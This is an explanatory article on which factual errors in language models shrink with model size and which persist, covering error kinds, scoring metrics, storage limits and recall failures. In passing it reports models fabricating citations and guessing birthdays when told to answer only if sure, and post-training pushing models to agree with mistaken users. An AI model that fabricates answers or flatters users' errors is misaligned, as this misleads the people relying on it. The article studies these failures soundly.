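# Which Factual Errors Shrink as Language Models Grow, and Which Persist

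## Kinds of factual error and how they are counted

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and all of them sometimes make factual errors. A factual error is a statement that is false or unsupported, such as a wrong date, a reference to a paper that does not exist, or a detail that does not appear in the document being summarised. Most researchers call these errors "hallucinations" and some call them "confabulations", though they do not all agree on which errors count.

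Larger models get more facts right, but not every kind of factual error necessarily shrinks with size. Some errors occur because the model had no room to store a fact, and larger models should make fewer of these. Others come from guessing when it would be better to decline, or from adding detail to a summary, and the effect of size on those is much less obvious. Published error rates for the same model can also seem to disagree only because they use different denominators.

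### How a model comes to state a fact

Suppose a user types "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". The model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If its training text gave Kalai's birthday often enough, the right date will get most of the probability. Otherwise, the model will probably still produce a date, because a date usually follows those words. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a model trained on error-free text can still produce false dates.

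The numbers used in the calculation are the model's parameters, and a model's size, or scale, is how many it has. During training, a program runs through an enormous body of text, the training data, and adjusts the parameters a little at a time so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. This phase produces a base model, which can do little besides continue a text. Nobody labels the sentences true or false, as OpenAI explained in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025). A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it has to store each birthday individually because birthdays follow none.

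Post-training then teaches the base model to follow instructions and answer in a preferred way. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training sequence for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, then a batch of long documents. In post-training, they learned from example answers, from pairs of better and worse answers, and from reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. One branch of the family also learned thinking, which means generating reasoning text before answering. Post-training affects factual errors because it shapes when a model declines to answer. It can also do harm, because it tends to make models agree with users even when the users are mistaken, according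 to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*.

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total number of parameters and the smaller number it uses for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, whose layers each contain eight parallel blocks, called experts. A small router picks two of the eight for every token. Mixtral has 47 billion parameters in total, but only about 13 billion are active for each token, so it needs roughly as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model. More recent models use a much smaller share of their parameters. The larger of the two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active.

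Factual knowledge seems to depend mainly on a model's total parameter count. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models of known size, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. This fits the idea that facts are stored across all the experts, including those idle for a given word.

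### Seven kinds of error

Sorted by cause, factual errors fall into roughly seven kinds.

- A wrong rare fact, where "rare" means that the fact appears few times in the training data. Li's example is the first year of Hackergame, a hacking contest at a Chinese university. It was 2014, and no reasoning will produce that year. A model that never stored it can only decline or offer some other plausible year.
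- A stored fact that the model fails to recall. The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, describe how a model may be able to say where Oasis first played and yet fail when the question is which famous band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact's presence in the parameters is its encoding, which shows when the model can complete the fact in its original context. Producing it when someone asks in another form is recall.
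- A fabricated citation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. DeepSeek's answer was "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning". A fabrication, more generally, is an error in which the model invents a thing that does not exist.
- A guess where the model should decline. The same team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The birthday is in autumn.
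- An answer to a question that has none. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, asked models about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died in 1819, 25 years before Nietzsche's birth.
- An unsupported addition. Say an article reports that a mayor has resigned, and the summary adds that she had served two terms. Ravichander and colleagues count this as an error even if she had, because the article does not mention it.
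- A repeated common falsehood. "Chloroquine can cure coronavirus" is one of the false claims in the same team's prompts. Plenty of people wrote something like it during the pandemic, and a model that asserts it may simply be reproducing its training data.

These kinds of error overlap. The model lacks the birthday because it is a rare fact, but it guesses a date anyway. Rarity and guessing are worth separating because a larger model might store that date and still guess when it lacks another.

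*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, instead divides errors into those that conflict with knowledge of the world and those that are unfaithful to a text the user supplied. *HAD* (2025) uses finer categories, separating failures of recall from faulty inferences and invented entities. Both classify errors mainly by what they look like, but an error's appearance is not a reliable guide to its cause. When Ravichander and colleagues searched training data for the origin of errors, they found that the names of nonexistent software packages, which looked like pure inventions, often appeared there word for word. For wrong statements about where US senators went to college, the data often also contained the correct information.

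### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

Errors are easiest to count on short questions with a single right answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses 6,000 difficult questions of this kind and sorts the replies into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it can't be certain without checking a source, that counts as not attempted. This last grade is for abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know.

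Let c, p, i and a stand for the number of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies. Then:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- wrong-answer share = i / (c + p + i + a)
- abstention rate = a / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The first three measures are proportions of all the questions. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the proportion of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly.

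The difference matters more than it may seem to. Take two invented models, each with 100 questions to answer and no partially correct replies.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 68 |
| Wrong | 35 | 22 |
| Declined | 35 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 30% | 68% |
| Wrong-answer share | 35% | 22% |
| Abstention rate | 35% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate | 35 / 70 = 50% | 22 / 32 = 69% |

Model B gives 13 fewer wrong answers than Model A, but its hallucination rate is 19 points higher. Wrong answers fell by about a third, while the number of questions not answered correctly fell by more than half, from 70 to 32, so a larger share of those questions got wrong answers. Someone who asks both models the same hundred questions will read fewer false statements from Model B, but when Model B doesn't give the right answer, it is less likely than Model A to decline.

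The two rates are also hard to compare because they cover different questions. Model B correctly answered at least 38 of the 70 questions that Model A missed. The 32 that Model B missed are presumably harder on average, and Model A might have guessed on those just as often. So a higher hallucination rate in a larger model does not by itself show that the larger model guesses more on the same questions.

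"Hallucination rate" also means different things in different papers. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions answered wrongly. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it reports that o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. If wrong answers are counted as Jackson and colleagues do, as a share of the questions a model did not get right, the hallucination rates would be 99% and 33%.

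A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, made the opposite mistake. It described AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then gave one model 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of the same total, because they add up to more than 100%. Multiplying the hallucination rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the share of all questions answered wrongly, which here is 88% of 46%, or about 40%.

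AA-Omniscience also reports a single net score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), in which a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. Model A would get −5 and Model B 46. Comparisons over time need care because the test changes. For *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Artificial Analysis, the firm behind the test, removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores dropped although the models had not changed.

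Long answers need another method, since a biography has no single right answer. Ravichander and colleagues break each response into small claims, check each claim against a reference source and calculate the fraction that the source doesn't support. A biography with 20 claims, 3 of them unsupported, scores 15%. They average this fraction over the responses in which the model did not refuse. One weakness is that a model can make fewer errors by saying less, as Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) observe in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*. Calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right, is measured separately.

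### What counts as evidence about size

Two models scored by the same measure on the same questions usually still differ in more than size. A controlled experiment would change only the number of parameters.

Hron and colleagues came close to that. They trained models from scratch, from about 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on facts from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Because they controlled the data completely, they could distinguish facts that a model had never been trained on from facts that it had been trained on but not retained, which is very hard to do with ordinary web text. For a fixed set of facts, larger and longer-trained models made fewer errors. This is the best kind of evidence about cause, but the largest of these models is about a thousandth the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, and none of them learned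 from normal prose, where the same fact appears in many wordings.

Among models that developers release for use, the best evidence on the effect of size comes from families whose models differ in size but had nearly identical training. Google's Gemma 3 family, which Calderon and colleagues tested, comes in 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Olmo 3 comes in 7 and 32 billion, and its developers also published the training data. The two DeepSeek-V4 models were trained on 32 and 33 trillion tokens, but one has more than five times as many total parameters as the other. Their developers report that the smaller model does worse on knowledge tests, which they attribute to its size, but gets comparable results on reasoning tests when it is allowed to think for longer.

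"Near-identical" is a matter of degree. The larger Olmo 3 model, for instance, received twice as much long-document training as the smaller one. Comparisons across many developers, like Li's, control for fewer differences but cover a wider range of models. If a pattern holds across 93 models from 19 developers, one company's training recipe is unlikely to fully explain it.

Successive commercial releases are weak evidence of how size affects factual errors, because the leading companies do not disclose the sizes of their closed models and they change the training data and post-training between releases. In Li's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models with thinking turned off, accuracy fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 67.6% for 4.7 and 61.9% for 4.8. If the relationship between accuracy and size in open models applied here, those scores would imply that the model shrank from about 1.3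 trillion parameters to 236 billion in two releases. Li rejects that reading because the later versions decline to answer far more often, and a declined question earns no credit. Similarly, if a company's new model gives fewer wrong answers than its last one, the cause may be size, post-training or both, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### Log-linear trends

Where sizes are known, scores on factual questions often follow a log-linear trend: each tenfold increase in size adds a fixed amount. As a formula,

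accuracy = α × log₁₀(size) + β

where α is the gain per tenfold increase and β sets the starting level. In Li's data α is about 15.9 percentage points. Going from 1 billion parameters to 10 billion adds about 16 points, going from 10 to 100 billion adds about 16 more, and so does going from 100 billion to a trillion. The gains are equal but the costs are not: the first of those steps takes 9 billion extra parameters and the last takes 900 billion. Doubling a model adds a little under 5 points.

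The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Li explains the straight line as a sum of curves. For questions of a given obscurity, accuracy stays near zero until models reach a certain size, then climbs, then flattens out. Questions of different obscurity start climbing at different sizes, so the average over all of them looks roughly straight across a wide range. The gain at each level of obscurity can differ greatly from the average. A tenfold increase added about 7 points on the easiest of Li's seven levels (where even small models do well), 30 on the fourth, and 2 on the most obscure.

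Li's scoring gives no credit for wrong or declined answers, so a log-linear rise in accuracy does not imply a log-linear fall in errors. A gain of 16 points means that 16 fewer questions in every hundred were answered wrongly or declined, and the split between the two depends on how readily each model declines.

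## Rare facts and the limits of storage

A major reason for the straight line in Li's data is that a model can store only a limited number of facts. The facts it lacks are mostly those that rarely appear in its training data.

### Why a founding year has to be stored

The year a university opened, like a birthday, follows no pattern that a model could learn. Li calculates that the missing information amounts to nine bits, or nine yes-or-no answers. If the university opened between about 1500 and 2025, there are roughly 500 candidate years, and nine answers are enough to pick out one of them (2⁹ = 512). Clues can narrow the range a little. For example, a university named after a politician probably didn't open before the politician was born.

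Some facts are easier than others to infer from related information. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models on a commercial table of company records and then tested them on companies left out of the training set. The models sometimes got a company's longitude right because its name contained the name of a region. They could also guess roughly how much capital a company had from whether it called itself a fruit shop or an investment company. Hron and colleagues held back part of their knowledge graph in the same way, and every model they trained got at least half of the held-back facts wrong. The names of the tracks on an album, for example, can't be inferred from the rest of the graph.

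### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated from controlled datasets that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits using a different method. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a critical re-run of Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, note that Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's figure drops to 1.4 for mixture-of-experts models. The usual range of 2 to 4 bits is therefore rough.

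At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters can store 2 billion bits. That would be enough for more than 200 million founding years at nine bits each, if the model used its full capacity for them.

Real models hold much less. Their parameters also have to handle grammar and reasoning. When Lu and colleagues trained a model on company facts and a text-classification task together, it memorised fewer facts. Redundant facts take up room too. Learning both who runs each company and which company each of those people runs took about as much room as learning two unrelated sets of facts.

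Repetition is probably the bigger obstacle. Lu and colleagues defined a model's capacity C as the largest number of facts of which it could reproduce at least 95% exactly. For a fixed number of passes through the data, C rose in a straight line with size. For a fixed size, it followed

C = C* − α · e^(−β·E)

where E is the number of passes, C* is the ceiling, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. With fewer than about 35 passes the models memorised almost nothing reliably, and they neared the ceiling only at about 1,000. Developers usually put a model through its training text about once, so a fact needs to appear many times in the text itself.

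From these trends, Lu and colleagues estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, a public database that then held about 15 billion facts, would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data. That is about 67 parameters per fact. A line fitted to their smallest models correctly predicted the capacity of a model eight times larger, but the Wikidata estimate extrapolates to one more than 3,000 times the size of the largest they trained.

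The larger DeepSeek-V4 model has since passed that size, although it is a mixture-of-experts model trained on ordinary text. Even with thinking turned on, it answered only 46% of the questions in Li's second most obscure group, most of which come from Wikidata. Evidently, a model can have enough parameters in theory and still not learn the right facts in training.

Hron and colleagues found much the same under tighter control. In their data each fact appeared exactly once per pass, so they knew how often a model had seen it. After up to 200 passes through their smallest dataset, which had about 6.5 million facts, the largest model still got about 5% of them wrong. The figure fell to about 1.5% when they removed the randomness from word choice, but the model then gave fewer of the valid answers to questions that have several. Getting errors down to 5% took at least 20 passes and a model about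 ten times larger than recommended by the standard rule for dividing computing power between model size and data. The long training also tended to make models worse on facts they had not seen.

When Hron and colleagues trained a model on ten times as many facts, it made more errors on the facts it had seen than a model of the same size trained for the same number of passes on the smaller dataset. More text usually gives a better model, probably because ordinary text repeats itself. A larger collection of web pages contains new facts that take up room in the model, but it also contains more mentions of the old ones. The larger dataset in this experiment added only new facts.

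### From a storage limit to a logarithm

Web text repeats some facts millions of times and most facts hardly at all. Li assumes that the frequencies follow Zipf's law, a power law first noticed in word counts, under which the tenth most common item appears about a tenth as often as the most common. Li derives the log-linear trend from this in a few lines. With the simplest assumptions filled in, the argument goes like this:

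1. A model with N parameters has room for K = cN facts, where c is a constant.
2. It stores the most frequent facts first, so it knows the facts ranked 1 to K and none of the others.
3. The fact ranked r appears in proportion to 1/r.
4. People ask about each fact as often as the text mentions it. Accuracy is then the share of all mentions that belong to stored facts. If there are M facts in total,

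   accuracy = (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) ≈ ln K / ln M

5. Because K = cN, ln K is ln N plus a constant, and accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of size.

Suppose there are a billion facts, and a model that stores the million that people ask about most gets 68% of questions right. A model ten times larger stores 10 million and gets 78%, and a model a hundred times larger stores 100 million and gets 89%. The first increase in size adds 9 million facts and the second adds 90 million, but each raises accuracy by about 11 points because people ask about the later facts much less often.

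The logarithmic relationship between model size and accuracy depends on the fourth assumption, about how questions are chosen, as well as on the model. The model that gets 89% of everyday questions right still lacks nine-tenths of the facts. If every fact were equally likely to be tested, however often people mention it, the same three models would score 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and accuracy would rise in proportion to size.

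The best early evidence for the second assumption came from Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They searched several training datasets for documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM's largest model, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of trivia questions right when about 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. The counts are a rough measure, since in a sample the team checked by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

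Two checks count against the idea that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a chosen set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, which suggests that it had depended on those documents.

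If the only mentions of a rare fact come early in training, later text may overwrite it. Lu and colleagues trained a model on companies' longitudes and then on book authors. The model reproduced 21% of the longitudes when trained on them alone, and none after the second round of training.

### Li's test of 93 open models

Li's 1,400 questions are the broadest test of the storage account so far. They come from four sources: 557 from Wikidata, 401 written by GPT-5, 345 about computer science researchers, and 97 written by hand or added to balance the set. They fall into seven equal tiers of obscurity. The first tier includes the capital of Norway, and the third includes the founding year of Hunan Normal University. One question in the seventh asks which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. (It's the Soyana.)

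Li compared scores with size for 93 open-weight models with published parameter counts, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). The fit is very close partly because the range of sizes is so wide; almost any sensible test would separate a model with 135 million parameters from one with a trillion. Individual models can still score far above or below what their size predicts. Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion parameters but scores like a model with 18 billion, while Nemotron-70B scores like one with 490 billion.

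Li's method of building the tiers also makes a straight line more likely. Six "landmark" models of increasing size set the boundaries between the seven tiers. The smallest has 0.5 billion parameters, and another has about a trillion. A question belongs to the third tier if the third landmark gets it right and the second doesn't. By construction, the smallest landmark answers one tier and the trillion-parameter one answers five. That 57-point gap spans 3.3 tenfold increases in size, so accuracy rises about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 Li measured across all 93 models. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong, judging them probably ambiguous. Some may have been questions on which larger models really do worse.

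The design can't explain why the 88 other models fall so near the same line, or the results on SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen without Li's landmarks. Among the ten open models for which Li found both a size and a published SimpleQA score, size accounted for 90% of the variation in scores.

The advantage of total over active parameters is probably smaller than Li's figures of 67% and 41% suggest. Sturgeon and Chan point out that most of the mixture-of-experts models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. When they instead estimated a model's size from its score, total parameters still did better, with a typical error of a factor of 1.49, compared with 1.69 for active parameters.

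Li's most robust result is that models have not become noticeably better at storing facts for their size. Li fitted the test scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to both size and release date. Scores at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Under the "densing law", a published trend in which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months, the gain on the same test would be 1.3 points a month. Models of a given size have clearly improved on reasoning tests, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rising by about 2 points a month.

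In the first version of the study, Sturgeon and Chan tested whether this finding held when they controlled for developer and model family, excluded the thinking models, excluded the landmarks, and changed the scoring. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero each time. A small improvement is still possible, since the top of Li's interval is equivalent to 4 points a year, nearly what a model gains from doubling in size. But someone who replaces a 2024 model with a 2026 model of the same size should expect better reasoning and roughly the same knowledge of obscure facts.

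Li's estimates of closed models' sizes from their scores are much less reliable. The 90% prediction interval spans a factor of about three in each direction, so a score typical of a 100-billion-parameter model could come from one with anywhere between about 31 and 320 billion. Only two of the models used to fit the line have more than a trillion parameters. The estimates also depend on which questions are included and how answers are scored. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan got 1.5 trillion after removing 131 ambiguous or wrong questions and correcting a mismatch between the paper's description of the scoring and its code. Li's revised version, which removes 89 questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, gives 4.7 trillion.

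Li replied to the criticism that an AI agent had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and called the method "merely an interesting idea and an early-stage study". That description is fair for the closed models. The trends across open models are based on published sizes and have held up much better.

Questions about computer science researchers make up 43% of the test's three most obscure tiers, so the results for those tiers may not carry over to other subjects, such as medieval history or plant species.

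### The quintillion-parameter forecast

In 2023 the outlook for rare facts seemed much worse. Kandpal and colleagues took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy against the logarithm of their size. The points fell almost exactly on a line (R² = 0.98). Extended, the line reached human accuracy at more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters, about 600,000 times the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. In their introduction they mention one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, which suggests that the data constrained the estimate only loosely.

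Li's tiers are the closest later comparison, although the questions are different. On the third tier, accuracy rises from near zero for models below 1 billion parameters to 97% for the best of the largest open models. Models of existing sizes can therefore recall many facts that small models almost never recall.

Extrapolating accuracy from model size along a straight line can mislead, as the sixth tier shows. Among open models, each tenfold increase in size adds only about 8 points there. With thinking turned on, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model scores 46% and GPT-5.5 scores 70%. At that rate, GPT-5.5 would need to be about a thousand times larger than DeepSeek-V4, with well over a quadrillion parameters, and nobody could plausibly have trained such a model. Either accuracy on these questions climbs more steeply once models are large enough, as Li's S-shaped curves imply, or GPT-5.5 had better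 training data. Kandpal and colleagues' forecast did not account for either possibility. The largest models they knew of had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, compared with 33 trillion for DeepSeek-V4, and a fact with 50 relevant documents in the smaller collection may have far more in the larger one.

The specific forecast now looks much too pessimistic for moderately rare facts, but it may still be broadly right for the rarest. The best models get only 22 to 28% of the seventh tier right, and Li thinks some of those correct answers are lucky guesses.

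### Names before details

Some facts about famous things are rare. Thousands of pages may mention a well-known bridge, but few of them include the year it opened. Li tested models on the names of institutions, bridges and places, and on the years they began. For the most prominent ones, models got the name right 73% of the time and the year 47%. For the most obscure, the figures were 30% and 26%.

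The kind of text that surrounds a fact also matters. Models do better than expected on the founding years of journals, perhaps because bibliographies are full of publication dates. They do worse on the founding years of towns, which often appear only in the history section of a Wikipedia page. Years are also easy to get wrong with confidence, since any four-digit number looks plausible. Models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of the questions about years and to less than 1% of those about capitals.

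If names are more common than details, a growing model should learn to recognise a thing well before it learns the details. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *KGHaluBench*. They asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of a randomly chosen Wikidata entry, including three specified facts, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic check first compared each answer with a description of the entry to see whether the model was writing about the right thing. Only answers that passed had their three facts checked.

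| Models | Wrong entity | Wrong or missing detail |
|---|---|---|
| Five open models, 8–32 billion parameters | 54.75% | about 52% |
| Larger proprietary models, sizes undisclosed | 11.91% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.64% | 52.46% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 10.88% | 27.46% |

Errors about which entity the question meant fell by more than three-quarters between the first two groups, while errors of detail fell by about half. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to size, but their "larger" models are closed ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size. The two Llama models make a better comparison because they belong to one family, and they show nearly the same pattern.

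Error rates still depend on more than size. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, mistook the entity in 27% of its answers, while Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, did so in 55%.

The contrast between the two kinds of error is probably somewhat exaggerated. A larger model passes the first check on more obscure entries, so its second check includes harder facts that the smaller model was never tested on. The second check also counts a missing fact as wrong, even if the answer contains no false statement. The first automatic check agreed with human judges only 79% of the time, and the second 88%. Still, about 40% of the stronger models' answers had exactly one of the three facts wrong or missing. These errors are easy to overlook because the answers are mostly right and about the right person.

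### Spotting the errors that remain

Since storage never becomes perfect, a program that flags wrong answers would help. Hron and colleagues trained such detectors for each of their models. The best detectors started as copies of the model and then learned to judge whether an answer was wrong.

Accuracy is a poor measure of an error detector when errors are rare. If a model errs 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Hron and colleagues therefore used a score that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, across every possible threshold. Detectors scored lower as models grew larger and made fewer errors. They concluded that larger models' remaining errors are harder to detect.

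Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a detector flagged answers at random, about half its flags would be correct when half the answers were wrong, but only about 5% would be correct when 5% were wrong. The combined score therefore tends to fall as errors become rarer, even if each error is just as easy to recognise as before. Hron and colleagues incorrectly describe the score as independent of the error rate, although they acknowledge elsewhere that the differing error rates strongly affected their detectors. Someone checking a large model's answers must still accept more false alarms per error found to catch the same share of its errors. This experiment doesn't settle whether a large model's false dates look any more like true ones than a small model's do.

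## Stored facts that the model fails to recall

A model can get a factual question wrong because it never stored the fact or because it stored the fact but can't recall it. On Li's test, a model that never stored the year of the first Hackergame scores the same as one that stored the year but can't produce it. Extra parameters give a model room to store missing facts, but they may help much less with recalling facts it has already stored. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to distinguish the two failures.

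### One fact, three tests

WikiProfile consists of 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions about each fact. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the facts and wrote the questions, then used web searches to remove questions with more than one right answer. Calderon and colleagues asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, and collected about 4.5 million answers.

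Each fact links two things in the order in which the article names them. In the Oasis example, the band comes first and the Boardwalk club second. The fact then goes through three tests:

1. Encoding. The model receives the article's text up to the point where the club's name should appear, and continues it. In another version the same text ends with a question about the club. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the answers to either version are right. Thinking stays off, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts.
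2. Recall without thinking. The model now gets no article, only four questions. Two ask where Oasis played their first show, and two ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. One question in each pair keeps close to the article's wording and the other sounds like something a person might type. More than half of the answers must be right on all four.
3. Recall with thinking. The model gets the same four questions and reasons before it answers.

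Suppose a model completes the article correctly seven times out of eight and nearly always names the club, but names Oasis in only three of its eight answers to one of the reversed questions. It has encoded the fact but can't recall it directly. If thinking raises its accuracy above half on each of the four questions, it can recall the fact with thinking.

The results sort every fact into one of five profiles:

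- Encoding failure: the model hasn't encoded the fact and can't answer the questions even with thinking.
- Recall failure: the model has encoded the fact but can't answer the questions even with thinking.
- Direct recall: the model has encoded the fact and can answer without thinking.
- Recall with thinking: the model has encoded the fact but needs thinking to answer.
- Inference without encoding: the model fails the completion test but answers correctly with thinking. It might know that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club, and put the two together.

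These rules make recall look worse than encoding because encoding requires one success out of two, while recall requires passing all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each question would pass all four 72% of the time. GPT-5, without thinking, passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded, but all four for about 65%. Someone who asks one ordinary question will therefore see fewer recall failures than the profiles suggest.

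When Calderon and colleagues raised the 50% threshold to 99%, the best models still encoded nearly all the facts and failed to recall many of them. A bigger worry than the threshold is that the article's text may contain enough clues for a model to guess the missing name. Gemini screened out facts that looked guessable, but it probably missed some.

### Encoding and recall as models grow

The effect of size is clearest in the four Gemma 3 models. In this table, the first four numeric columns are percentages of all facts, and the last is the share of encoded facts that the model recalls directly. Inference without encoding accounts for less than 1% in every row.

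| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Direct recall, share of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 6% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 56.7 | 28.9 | 3.6 | 10.4 | 24% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 35.3 | 32.8 | 7.4 | 23.6 | 37% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 47% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 65% |
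| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 74% |

Encoding failures fell from 85% of the facts in the smallest Gemma model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. As a share of all failures, recall failures rose from about 13% to 58%.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that in this family, a larger model stores more facts but does not necessarily have better access to them. However, the last column shows that the largest Gemma model directly recalls 47% of the facts it has encoded, compared with 6% for the smallest. Recall failures grew as a share of all facts because the number of encoded facts grew fivefold, leaving many more that the model could fail to recall. The few facts the small model encodes are also probably the best known, which should make them the easiest to recall. Size therefore seems to improve recall, but more slowly than it improves encoding.

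GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the strongest models in the study, had encoded 95% and 98% of the facts, so storing more could hardly help them. Without thinking, they failed to recall 34% and 26% of the facts despite having encoded them. With thinking, those figures fell to 12% and 11%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already encoded 97.5% of the facts but failed to recall 18%, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro. Recall can evidently improve even when encoding has little room to, though the developers don't disclose the sizes of these models.

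### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures are much more common for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages (rare facts) with facts from the most-viewed fifth (popular facts). Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded rare facts and 84.6% of the encoded popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Ten of the 13 models had a much wider gap in recall than in encoding. The exceptions were the three smallest Gemma models, which had not encoded many of the rare facts.

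Some of the errors that Kandpal and colleagues attributed to rare facts may therefore have been failures to recall stored facts, since they measured only whether answers were right. However, page views are a rough proxy for how often a fact appears in training data, because a little-read article can contain a fact that many other pages repeat.

The order of the two names also matters. Models are often worse at recalling the band from the club than the club from the band, which researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the questions followed the article's order and 74% when they reversed it. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse on reversed questions. None of the 104 comparisons between article-like and everyday phrasing showed a statistically significant difference.

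The reversal gap mostly vanished when the models could choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 then did better on the reversed questions than on the direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but fail to produce it in one. But multiple choice may not show that, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can check where Oasis first played, which needs only the original direction. Either way, the model has stored the fact, and more storage capacity would not obviously help it recall the band's name.

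### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Step-by-step reasoning helped models trained to think recall facts, even for questions that don't require reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. When they reasoned, these models recalled 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had missed when answering directly. For facts they had not encoded, the figure was below 20%.

Thinking made these models' answers more consistent, which chance alone would not explain. If thinking only made answers more varied, one of the eight would be more likely to be right by chance, but the answers would become less consistent. The Gemma models, which have no special training for thinking and were only prompted to reason step by step, fit the luck explanation better. They got more questions right at least once but fewer right nearly every time.

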